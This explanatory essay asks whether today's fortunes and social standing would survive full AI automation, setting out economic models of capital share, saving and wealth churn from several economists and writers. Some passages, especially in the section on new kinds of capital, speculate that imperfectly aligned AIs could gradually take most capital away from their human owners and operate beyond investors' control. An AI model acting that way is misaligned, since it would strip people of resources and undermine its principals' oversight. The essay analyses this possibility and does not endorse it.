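# Whether Wealth and Status Would Survive the Transition to Advanced AI

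## What it would mean for wealth and status to carry over

Economists, AI researchers and bloggers disagree about what would happen to existing fortunes if AI could do essentially all the work people are now paid to do. Some expect whoever is rich at that point to stay rich, perhaps for ever. Others expect earlier wealth to matter very little, because AI systems will not respect it, or governments will share it out, or goods will become so plentiful that hardly anyone needs it. "The transition" means the period in which AI goes from assisting human workers to doing essentially all their work, and then surpasses them.

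A surgeon in her forties might own shares in AI companies and a house at the edge of a city, and have a profession that makes people listen to her. What would the shares, the house and her professional status each be worth to her after the transition?

The shares look safest. They entitle her to part of the profits of the firms whose products replace everyone else's labour, and they might rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else. But she could invest in the right industry and still choose the wrong firm. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World...*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls that the computing revolution failed to enrich IBM and the internet failed to enrich Yahoo. He adds that the chip designer Nvidia does purely intellectual work, which a sufficiently capable AI could replace. The terms of an investment can also limit the gain. OpenAI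 once capped its investors' return at a hundred times their stake and assigned everything beyond that to a nonprofit.

An economist would distinguish the building from the land under it. People made the building, and robots could make more like it. Land, in economics, covers roughly every fixed fact about the world that is neither human work nor an improvement. In the online discussion *Which investments for aligned AI outcomes*, one contributor makes fun of the idea of buying suburban houses for their land. His example of valuable land is a cubic metre of central Manhattan next to the stock exchange, where AI traders would gain time because signals can't travel faster than light. Alexander is more optimistic about land in general. If humanity multiplies and spreads through space, he expects anything that later generations can't make more of, including land on Earth, to become much more expensive.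 The surgeon's plot could be extremely valuable or worth no more than an ordinary field, depending on whether future buyers want land anywhere on Earth or only in a few places.

Her profession is the hardest to value because it gives her a salary, a reputation and a set of acquaintances. She would lose the salary if AI performed surgery better and more cheaply, but the reputation and acquaintances might last longer. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) imagines a future in which people matter because of something they or someone close to them did before the transition, much as a feudal family might trace its rank to an ancestor who fought in the right battle. His example is an uncle on the technical staff of OpenAI. (L Rudolf L is the pen name of Rudolf Laine. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most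 kinds of work.) In that future, knowing the right engineer could help the surgeon's children more than her thirty years in medicine.

### Basic concepts

Labour is human effort, mental or physical, that produces something of value. Capital is everything else that is productive, such as machines, data centres, software and land, together with the legal claims on it, such as the surgeon's shares. Laine uses "capital" slightly differently, to mean capital goods plus the money that can pay for them, and says "money" when he wants to leave the goods out. The distinction matters because a power station that runs data centres and a drawer of banknotes may be worth the same today but very different amounts later.

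The capital share is the fraction of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, the speakers say that about 60 percent of income goes to wages and 30 to 40 percent to capital. They find it incredibly surprising that wages still take so much after all the automation since the Industrial Revolution. These figures don't show who receives each type of income. A surgeon who owns shares may receive both a salary and dividends. Her neighbour with no savings receives only a wage, and if the labour share fell towards zero he would depend on what others chose to give him.

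Full automation is the limiting case in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, without human labour, and capital is abundant. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its designers or principals intend, so the word means little unless we specify whose intentions. An AI aligned with a company's chief executive might treat the surgeon's shares quite differently from one aligned with a parliament.

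The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. If half a population owned nothing and the other half owned equal amounts, the coefficient would be 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the two halves swapped places. So a forecast that inequality will stay high or rise does not imply that the people who are rich today will stay rich.

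Status is non-monetary standing, such as office, reputation, family name, connections and privileged access. Wealth and status are fungible to the extent that one can be converted into the other, as when a donation buys a politician's attention or a famous name attracts investors. Much of Laine's essay is about a related conversion, of money into results. He argues that money now buys machines easily but talent badly, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often attached to a mission that no salary can compete with. With AI, anyone with enough computer chips could run copies of a brilliant artificial researcher. He therefore expects money to accomplish far more than it does now, and talent and hard work to stop helping people who start without money to get ahead.

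### Three claims behind one phrase

People who argue over whether "money will matter" after the transition may have any of three claims in mind. The money claim is that money and prices will still exist. The ranking claim is that people's order by wealth will stay roughly the same. The saving claim is that saving money now to spend after the transition is a good plan.

The claim about money is the most modest. Laine supports it by noting that prices carry information between people who trade and that even an extremely productive economy has finite resources to allocate. He makes an exception for a world in which one AI system does all the economic planning.

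Alexander, restating Laine's case, offers a reason the ranking by wealth would persist. If everybody has access to about equally good AI investment advisers, everybody earns the same rate of return, and all fortunes grow in proportion. Someone with $10 million and someone with $100,000 could both see their wealth double every month, and the first would remain a hundred times richer as long as both spent the same fraction of their wealth. If wages also disappear, most people without capital lose their way of acquiring it, and the initial ranking becomes permanent.

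Even if a dollar survives the transition and grows in value, it is worth saving only if what it buys later matters more to its owner than what it would buy now.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. If a government taxed every fortune down to the same level, money would still buy things, but the old ranking would be gone. If a ruler abolished money and handed out goods according to people's former wealth, the ranking would outlast money. Everyone might keep their place in a society so rich that its poorest member could buy whatever he liked, and then a saver would have given up holidays and a bigger flat for nothing. Saving might also pay because the old ranking broke down, if shares bought out of a modest salary made their owner richer than families who had been wealthy for centuries.

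### How the current debate began

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued before Laine's essay that AI could freeze the distribution of wealth. *Machine intelligence and capital* begins from the fact that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. Christiano explains that people are the most important resource, and nobody who controls wealth in one generation can really control the people of the next. But whoever makes machines can usually own and direct them. He suggests that once machines do the work, a person who holds 1 percent of the world's resources and reinvests patiently might keep that share for a very long time.

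By 2021, readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write, were debating what AGI would mean for investments. *We need a standard set of community advice...* proposed shared investment guidance, and one commenter replied that money would be "practically worthless" after AGI. Others objected that shares might be a claim on whatever AGI produces, and that people would still pay for other people's services. The first commenter's main point turned out to be that a donation could help prevent a catastrophe only if it was made before AGI.

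Laine's essay, published on 28 December 2024, opened by calling the phrase "money won't matter post-AGI" odd and most likely wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly and now runs the AI Futures Project, replied beneath it as someone who uses the phrase. He explained that he meant saving up for the future economy is a bad strategy, not that the economy would lack money, though it might. His reasons were that humans might lose control of the AI, there might be a war, or those in charge might redistribute wealth, either more equally or to people favoured by the AI project's leaders. He added that if a planet came to cost what a house costs now, owning a whole planet instead of half of one would add little to the owner's life.

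Almost none of this affects the claim that prices will persist, and Laine had not set out to defend saving. He replied that Kokotajlo's conclusion about saving seemed reasonable and probably correct, and conceded that opening with the slogan had been confusing. He later added a note at the top of the essay, saying that too many readers had taken "capital" to mean just money and that his main point was that replacing labour weakens society's incentives to care about people while entrenching those who already have power.

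Three other commenters disagreed with Laine's essay for reasons that had little to do with Kokotajlo's. One denied the money claim. This commenter could not see why a superintelligence would need an economy of any kind, since the first such system would control everything. The other two denied the ranking claim. One of them accepted that the future would be unequal but expected that value would move to whatever new bottlenecks limited production, and that the old powers would split up as it moved. The other remarked that Roman emperors, medieval lords and the industrialists of the Gilded Age had all thought their systems permanent. The four critics' views also conflict with one another.

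### The chain of conditions

For the surgeon's shares to make her well off after the transition, in a way that makes a difference to her, all of the following have to hold:

1. Humans survive.
2. Somebody or something enforces human ownership.
3. The particular asset she holds keeps its value.
4. Nobody redistributes it.
5. There is still something worth buying.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Alexander puts human extinction first among his reasons for doubting the frozen ranking, and is surprised that so few people consider it a deeper problem than inequality. But people could also survive, even comfortably, under AI systems that ignored records of who owns shares. A share is only an entry in such a record, and its worth depends on what courts, police and eventually machines will do to uphold it.

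People whose property rights are secure can still lose their position if they own the wrong assets. If the economy grows a thousandfold, a bond that pays a fixed sum will keep paying it, but its holder will fall in the wealth ranking. Bitcoin has a fixed supply, but Alexander worries that superintelligences would design a much better cryptocurrency and leave Bitcoin holders with nothing. Redistribution differs from a failure of enforcement because the law still works, and a legislature uses it to tax large holdings.

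The last condition is a matter of degree. No matter how productive machines became, they could not make more authentic relics of the twentieth century or a second beach as good as the best one. Economists call such things positional goods when their value depends on other people not having them. If little else remained scarce, the surgeon would still have a fortune but fairly few uses for it.

All five conditions have to hold, so someone can be fairly confident in each and still doubt that all of them will. Someone who gave each condition an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give all five together about 33 percent. The 80 percent is only an illustration, and nobody has a solid figure for any of the five. The surgeon also wouldn't necessarily be worse off if a condition failed. Under generous redistribution, she might lose most of her shares and still live better than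 she does now.

Status depends on its own chain of conditions, which can fail at different points. No register records a reputation, so it lasts only while somebody remembers it and cares. She could lose her medical standing even if every property deed were honoured. In the world Kokotajlo describes, an AI project's leaders decide who gets what according to whom they favour, so her shares might be worthless and an old friendship might help her a great deal. When asked about preparation, Laine said that if he had to pick one thing for a bystander to build up, he would choose social connections over money, because they help in more of the possible futures.

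### Who holds which position

Laine holds that people with significant capital when AI replaces labour will, by default, gain a permanent advantage. Christiano thinks it plausible, but far from certain, that the distribution of influence will become lastingly fixed. Alexander finds this prospect less compelling after listing ways it could fail, and he thinks one of them, taxation by democratic governments, is fairly likely. Simon Lermen denies that human property would survive superintelligence at all.

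Kokotajlo advises against saving. So does Elon Musk, who thinks coming abundance makes it pointless, according to Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement*. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* advises people in their thirties or younger that a dollar usually does them more good now than after 2050, though a reader objects that invested money might by then buy fractions of galaxies. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in August 2025, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recommended saving more. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* takes a position between saving nothing and saving extra. Much of the popular interest comes from the fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass" of people who had no capital when wages disappeared. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel support that fear with an economic model in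 which full automation concentrates wealth among those who already own capital.

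## How full automation could preserve or widen gaps in wealth

For about two centuries, buying machines has mostly made other people's labour more valuable. A farmer who buys a second tractor needs a second driver, and has to outbid the neighbours to hire one. If AI could drive the tractor, the farmer wouldn't have to hire anybody. The economic argument that automation would preserve or widen gaps in wealth starts from this change, and assumes that something still enforces ownership.

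### Why more capital has meant higher wages

If a saver invests in new machines while the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, because fewer workers are available to run it. This lowers the rent that all machines can earn, including those that other savers already own. Each worker now has more equipment and produces more in an hour, so firms competing for workers bid wages up. The saver gains, but capital owners as a group may not.

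In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own the oases in a desert. An owner who digs one more oasis earns more and barely changes the price of water. If all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls by more than the quantity rises, so their combined income shrinks and everyone who drinks the water benefits.

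How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for equipment. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, firms with an elasticity of 2 will use about 20 percent more equipment per worker. With an elasticity of 0.5 they will use about 5 percent more. Economists often put this into a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

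$$Y = A\left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour, $A$ is the level of technology, $\alpha$ is the weight of capital in production and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. In a competitive market a machine earns what one more machine would add to output. Multiplying that by the number of machines and dividing by output gives the capital share, where $k$ is capital per worker:

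$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\alpha k^{\rho}}{\alpha k^{\rho} + 1 - \alpha}$$

If the elasticity is below 1, $\rho$ is negative and the capital share falls as capital accumulates. If the elasticity is above 1, the share rises towards 100 percent. If it is exactly 1, the share stays at $\alpha$.

Take a capital weight of 0.4, start with one unit of capital per worker, and multiply that by ten while technology stays the same.

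| | At the start | Tenfold capital, elasticity 0.5 | Tenfold capital, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.48 |
| Wage | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| Capital income per worker | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.36 |
| Return per unit of capital | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Capital share | 40% | 6% | 68% |

When the number of machines grows tenfold, their owners' income falls to a quarter of its former level at the lower elasticity and rises almost sixfold at the higher one. Wages rise in both cases, and they nearly double even at the higher elasticity, where labour's share of income drops from 60 to 32 percent. The argument about inequality therefore doesn't depend on anyone's pay falling.

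As machines accumulate, the return on capital keeps falling towards zero if the elasticity is 0.5, and at some point saving stops being worthwhile. If the elasticity is 2, the return in this example never drops below 16 percent, before subtracting wear and tear. Capital might then keep growing out of its own output, which is roughly what people mean by robots building robots.

### Piketty's thesis and the case against it

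The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from generation to generation until something like a large war interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. But concentrated wealth produces very unequal incomes only if capital receives a large share of all income. Piketty's argument therefore requires capital's share to rise as capital accumulates, which happens only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1.

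Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about this. The capital share in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent for a very long time, which would be a strange coincidence if machines could easily replace people. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which strongly supports low substitutability between capital and labour, at least for the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the bottleneck. If capital could already grow without workers, every improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady pace.

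Piketty's own evidence came from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was scarce relative to output and its share of income dipped. With an elasticity below 1, scarcity should have raised the share. But one dip in two countries is thin support for a general law, and Trammell and Patel argue that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and prices.

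But all these observations come from economies in which machines required human workers. If AI and robots remove that requirement, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor rises above 1 and Piketty's mechanism starts to work. The further the past elasticity was below his estimate, the bigger the change would be.

### From today's incomes to today's shareholdings

The Gini coefficient for income in the United States, before redistribution, is 0.42. For wealth it is 0.75, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, income would become proportional to wealth as capital's share of income rose to 100 percent, and the income Gini would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75.

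Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go higher, because poorer people tend to own capital that is less likely to gain value. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Firms are more likely to gain value, but the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and the bottom half owns 1 percent. Even if ownership were equal within each of these groups, the Gini coefficient for shares would be about 0.9, and it is surely higher because shares are so unevenly distributed within the top 1 percent. Ownership of young private companies is even more concentrated.

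The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

This calculation assumes that today's pattern of ownership will continue, but it doesn't show whether today's owners will hold the top places. It also assumes that shares will keep paying human shareholders. The arithmetic is simple, and the weakest part is probably the guess about which assets will gain. Trammell and Patel themselves note that when railways spread, most of the gains went to people who shipped goods, and relatively little went to the railways' owners.

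### Saving and the widening gap

Income inequality would level off, at a Gini of perhaps 0.95, if after full automation everyone

1. faced the same tax rate,
2. suffered no shocks to their wealth,
3. saved the same fraction of their income, and
4. earned the same return.

If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, every fortune would grow at the same speed. Trammell and Patel doubt that either condition would hold, and small differences compound quickly when returns are high.

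Two hypothetical families live on investments that return 30 percent a year. One starts with a hundred times as much as the other and reinvests 90 percent of its income, so its fortune grows by 27 percent a year. The poorer family reinvests half of its income, so its fortune grows by 15 percent a year. After 20 years, the gap has grown from 100-to-1 to about 730-to-1. With a return of 5 percent and the same reinvestment rates, it would have grown only to about 147-to-1. At the higher return, the poorer family has sixteen times what it started with, so it hasn't become poor in any ordinary sense.

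Under present conditions, heavy saving by the rich limits inequality because it lowers the return on everyone's capital and raises the wages of people who have none. Full automation removes this limit. If some people persistently save more than others, they end up with the highest incomes, and the gap between their incomes and everyone else's keeps growing. It matters little whether today's rich are the ones who save the most.

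Unequal returns are harder to predict. Some of the fastest growth happens in young firms that only founders, early employees and large investors can buy into, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. But Trammell was fairly relaxed about this on Patel's podcast in June 2026. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public before long, and guessed that it would keep getting easier for ordinary people to buy a stake in the whole economy. If so, most of the widening in the wealth gap would have to come from differences in saving.

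Full automation could also stop poor countries from catching up with rich ones. For the past 75 years or so, poor countries have on average grown faster because they have plenty of labour that isn't producing as much as it could. A country could import modern equipment, learn to use it, and get far more out of the same workers. Trammell and Patel credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with pointing out that poor countries lose this way of catching up once machines replace labour. The equipment would be just as productive in a place with no workers, so incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with.

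Oil or minerals might help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners often own them. On the podcast, Trammell suggested that governments outside the AI supply chain should buy into it soon, through a national investment fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases of shares. Young people without capital would face a similar problem. Today they can work, save some of their wages and own capital by the time they retire. If full automation meant they could never earn enough to save, they would have only the capital their parents gave them.

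### Christiano's earlier model

Christiano published a similar argument in May 2014 that didn't use elasticities. He begins with a model he calls naive, in which whoever controls the world's resources now also controls what those resources produce. If everyone reinvested everything, everyone's share would stay the same. But some people spend instead, so their shares shrink until very patient investors hold nearly everything, and the distribution hardly changes after that.

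He then explains why the world is nothing like this today and how machine intelligence could change that. Somebody who owns 1 percent of all capital now collects only about 0.3 percent of world income, since most income goes to wages. If machines did the work, the owner of 1 percent of the machines would also collect 1 percent of the income that now goes to wages. Rich people also die and have to trust managers whose aims differ somewhat from theirs, whereas a machine manager could pursue its owner's exact aims indefinitely.

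Governments also tax and confiscate wealth. Christiano's answer to this is more speculative. If machines gained political representation and 1 percent of them shared an owner's values, he sees no particular reason to expect politics to work against those values.

Christiano's argument tracks values rather than families. A set of aims could still guide its 1 percent of the world long after the people who first had them were gone, and he worries that a large part of the world might pass to machines whose aims nobody chose. His argument depends heavily on owners being able to set what their machines value. If they can't do that reliably, they could lose wealth faster than they do now. Trammell and Patel's argument requires less control over the future. They also predict more inequality than Christiano does, because in their account a large share can grow as well as last.

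### Does labour's share have to reach zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share but argues that the share wouldn't necessarily reach 100 percent. For accumulation to take it there, capital would have to keep growing without limit. Investors will add capital only while the return rewards them for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year, and makes up for machines that wear out or go out of date. Albrecht thinks AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value each year, largely because next year's hardware is so much better. The return would then have to stay above about 33 percent a year, however much capital there already is.

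Albrecht therefore distinguishes three cases. In the historical case, capital's share of income remains at 30 to 40 percent. In the transition case, it rises to 50, 60 or even 70 percent and stops there. In Trammell and Patel's case, labour's share shrinks towards zero. He objects that they jump to the third case and ignore the transition case, where the economy could spend a long time.

In the CES example, capital's eventual share of income depends heavily on the return investors require. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls towards 16 percent as capital accumulates. If investors require 33 percent, they would stop when they had about twice the capital they began with, and capital's share would settle at around 48 percent. The share would settle at 80 percent if they required only 20 percent, and would keep rising if they required less than 16 percent.

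But the example holds technology fixed, and AI is unlikely to leave it fixed. Doubling $A$ raises the minimum return from 16 to 32 percent. Raising capital's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 instead, as machines take over more tasks, raises it to 36 percent. Obsolescence also has a benefit for investors. A chip loses value because the same money now buys a better one, so each year's saving adds more computing power than the last. Albrecht lists cheaper machines among the things that could keep accumulation going, and a few decades of rapid progress might make machines much cheaper.

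He also points out that the data don't show an elasticity above 1. That is a good reply to Piketty and a weaker one to Trammell and Patel, because past data describe looms and tractors. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, counts AI systems as additional workers instead. He uses the special case of the CES function in which the elasticity is exactly 1:

$$Y = A L^{a} K^{b}$$

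Suppose $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.4, and AI workers as productive as people make the workforce ten times larger. If other capital doesn't grow, wages fall by about 60 percent. If it also grows tenfold, wages stay the same. In both cases, humans become a tenth of the workforce and their share of total income as workers falls from 60 percent to 6 percent, while the owners of the AI workers receive 54 percent. This result requires machines to count as labour, but it doesn't require an unusual elasticity of substitution between labour and capital.

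Barnett is mainly concerned about the level of wages. He estimates a roughly one in three chance that wages fall below what a person needs to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century, because land and energy will eventually limit production. He argues that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, but that this guarantees only that somebody would hire them at some wage, which could be too low to buy food. Trammell and Patel leave open that wages could be very high, but their forecast of inequality holds whether wages are high or low.

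Income would also be very unequal in Albrecht's transition case. Even if every worker earned the same wage, capital income might be as concentrated as American shareholdings, which have a Gini of 0.9. With a capital share of 70 percent, the Gini for all income would then be 0.7 times 0.9, or 0.63, equal to South Africa's record. But people without capital could still earn a useful wage and save part of it.

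### Would people still pay for people?

People can keep earning a living through work only if some work stays human. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas (2026) expects this to be work where the person is part of what the customer is buying, such as that of teachers, nurses, therapists, chefs and performers. He calls this the relational sector. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, people become richer in real terms and spend more of their money on things that don't get cheaper. Something similar happened with American farming, whose share of workers fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to under 2 percent now, though people eat at least as much. A surgeon might let machines do all the cutting and still earn a living by explaining the diagnosis and sitting with the patient.

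Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives a neat example of how strong this effect could be. Suppose people get the following satisfaction from machine-made goods $K$ and human-made goods $L$:

$$u(K,L) = 10(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L})$$

Even a mild preference for human work can raise labour's share. Suppose machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods only one, labour ($L$) is fixed at 1, and prices follow what an extra unit of each good is worth to the buyer. Human-made goods then take about 9 percent of spending when capital ($K$) is 1, 52 percent when it is 5, and 99 percent when it is 10. This happens because people have so many machine-made goods that they would rather have more of what humans provide, such as another concert.

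Trammell doesn't expect this, mainly because people keep inventing things. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on songs. Instead, people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones, and the wage bill for arts, entertainment and recreation in the United States is still under 0.6 percent of GDP. He adds that human services also take up the customer's time, so if machine-made experiences are far better, people might not want to spend an hour with a human performer even for free.

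Imas has some evidence that people care who made a thing. In one experiment, being the only copy raised the value bidders placed on a human-made art print by 44 percent, compared with 21 percent for an AI-made print. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio is larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also notes that relational sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans. This figure is weaker evidence, because hospitals now hire nurses partly for the things machines can't yet do, and nobody knows how much patients would pay for the human presence alone. Imas made a similar point on Patel's podcast, where he called for a "Manhattan Project for data" on questions like this.

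In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell objects to using the habits of today's rich as a guide. The rich have spent more than the poor on human-made things since the Dark Ages, and society has become hundreds of times richer since then, yet the share of spending on human performers is still close to zero. For the very long run, this history is probably better evidence than a survey of one year's spending, which can't include the effect of new inventions.

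Imas accepts that labour's total share may shrink and argues only that it won't shrink to nothing. The distribution of wealth also depends on what rich people do with the money they don't spend. Patel mentioned on the podcast that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares. If robots build the data centres, reinvested profits pay no wages, and a few owners who would rather accumulate wealth than spend it could eventually reduce labour's share by themselves.

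### The labour share so far

American workers received 52.7 percent of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous year, output per hour grew 2.4 percent, while hourly pay grew 0.7 percent after inflation. Workers' share of output was 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. On a broader measure, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

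These figures fit Trammell and Patel's forecast, but they would also fit others. Most of the fall since the 1950s came before anybody was using AI at work. Quarterly movements are also unreliable. The bureau's figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1 percent in Indeed Hiring Lab's chart and 53.7 percent by the time Quartz reported it in June. On the podcast, Imas cited work by the economist Andrew Atkeson suggesting that the share hasn't fallen at all under constant accounting rules.

 

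A falling labour share also doesn't show which part of the production function has changed. Machines could be getting easier to substitute for workers, which would mean a higher elasticity. Or they could be taking over more tasks, which raises capital's weight and can raise its share even while the elasticity stays below 1. Only a higher elasticity would end the old correction, in which further saving by the rich raises everybody else's wages.

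Trammell suggested on the podcast looking at whole supply chains. Computers and electronics are among the most automated products in the United States, yet if one counts everyone who helped make the parts and machinery, capital's share of their value has held steady at around 50 percent. He expects capital's share to eventually reach 100 percent for some goods.

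## Whether the same people would stay rich

Wealth could be as concentrated in 2060 as it is today, even if none of today's richest people were still among the richest. The richest might instead be heirs of today's billionaires, founders who are still unknown, or AIs.

### How the ranking could freeze

Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and had less money for most of its history, but it is now far ahead of Blue Origin. Laine uses the two companies to show that money competes badly with talent, since it's hard to see what Bezos could have bought to change the result. This helps people who start without money, because an investor who can't build a rocket needs somebody who can, and usually has to leave that person a good part of the company.

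If AI could do a founder's work, investors wouldn't need founders. Laine imagines venture capital funds turning money directly into hundreds of start-ups run by AIs. He expects most other routes to wealth and status to close too. Scientists would lose theirs within a few years, because AI improves quickly wherever answers are easy to check. Thinkers like Keynes and Hayek had influence partly because genius was rare, and a flood of AI-written ideologies would end that rarity. He thinks politics would change least, since most people probably want human politicians. But he suspects that a politically gifted person would do better inside an AI company than in a parliament, because fewer rivals at the company would have the same gift.

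Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion through an argument about finance. Founders and early employees own much of today's fastest-growing young firms, so the biggest new fortunes don't all go to the biggest investors of the past. This "wealth churn" would stop once the entrepreneurs were AI systems, a form of capital that people could own and leave to their children.

Skill at investing would also stop helping if everybody with the same budget for advice got equally good AI advice. But richer people could still earn higher returns, because they can spend more on advice. Suppose that advice costing $1 million a year adds two percentage points to an investor's return. Somebody with $1 billion would gain $20 million from it, while somebody with $10 million would gain only $200,000, less than the advice costs. Even if everybody had access to the same advisers, the gaps between fortunes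 would then grow, though their order would stay the same. Trammell and Patel also allow that some trading firms may profit for a while from knowledge they gathered before the transition, but expect that knowledge to become outdated.

Laine's argument is persuasive if anyone with money can buy AI labour as good as anyone else's. It is weaker if a developer keeps its best systems for itself, because then even a billion dollars wouldn't buy access to them. Cheap AI might also help poorer people first. A rich litigant can often win by creating paperwork until the other side can't afford its lawyers, but this stops working if the other side has an AI lawyer that costs almost nothing. Laine agrees that this is an important benefit. He also calls the present perhaps the last and greatest opportunity for human ambition, so he doesn't think the ranking is fixed yet.

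### New kinds of capital

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks existing owners would lose their position even if nobody broke the law or took anything from them. He grants that humans might own all the capital when the transition begins. He cites the landed aristocracy as a precedent, since it owned most of the capital when industrialisation began and still lost its dominance.

He argues that a rapid transition creates new kinds of capital, which might include computing power on a new scale, AI systems, or whole artificial minds. This capital earns far more than the old, at least initially, and people who own a lot of the old kind have no advantage in recognising it. They may even be slower, because moving a large fortune is costly and the new businesses look strange to them.

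An aristocrat who had held shares in every canal, mill and railway would have done well, but owners today would find it hard to spread their money that widely. An index fund covers only firms that are already large enough to list, while in a transition most of the growth goes to newcomers. Nobody today can buy a slice of every start-up, even in Silicon Valley alone. Some of the best firms also need very little outside money because they grow out of their own revenue, so their founders never have to sell much of them.

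Millidge then supposes that the old owners are nearly perfect at getting into new ventures but lose 1 percent of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of growth. After 69 rounds, their share has halved. If they keep only half their share in each round, which Millidge thinks is closer to how economies have really worked, they have less than 1 percent of their original share after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so the conditions that make an old fortune grow fastest in absolute terms may also shrink its share fastest.

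This calculation assumes that no wealth flows back to the old owners, which seems too strong. Newcomers also lose ground to later newcomers, and some of what they lose could return to the old owners. But Millidge expects wealth to flow mostly one way, because the people running a new business know more about it than the people financing it. A landlord knew roughly what each field would yield and could set the rent to match. He didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the manufacturer kept most of the gain. Investors also have little control over managers, and would have less over AI managers that think faster than investors do and work in industries investors don't understand.

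If AIs could own property, Millidge expects them to end up on the better-informed side and gradually acquire most of the capital. Jan Kulveit, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, finds this convincing and expects the human share to fall to roughly zero. Zvi Mowshowitz argues more bluntly in *Dos Capital* that the best returns would go to whichever AIs were instructed to seek them, so AIs that could hold capital would end up with all of it. If the law didn't let AIs own anything, the wealth would pass to other humans instead, and they would become the new rich.

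A reader of Millidge's essay raised what seems to me the best objection, if I may put it that way of a comment thread.

If owners could reliably align AIs with their own interests, the information gap would disappear, because the AI managers, analysts and founders they dealt with would all be working for them. It would be as if an aristocrat with 5 percent of England's capital also had the complete loyalty of 5 percent of its industrialists. Millidge's argument therefore depends on alignment being imperfect, or on many capable AIs working for nobody.

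### A house, a pasture and a share in an AI firm

Two people with equal fortunes could later differ greatly in wealth because of what they own. The median American house costs about $411,000, and Trammell and Patel point out that this would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's price therefore comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, which may matter less when nobody commutes to a job. Trammell and Patel expect quadrillionaires to bid for the world's most beautiful beach but not for a million family homes around Kansas City.

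A stake in a young AI firm is much more likely to soar in value, but most people can't get one. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Outsiders can't easily judge what secret technology is worth, and publishing it would destroy some of its value. Large investors can afford to investigate, so they will pay more than the public would, and the firm stays private. Extreme inequality could make this worse, because a firm would gain little by listing its shares for everyone else if a few people owned nearly everything.

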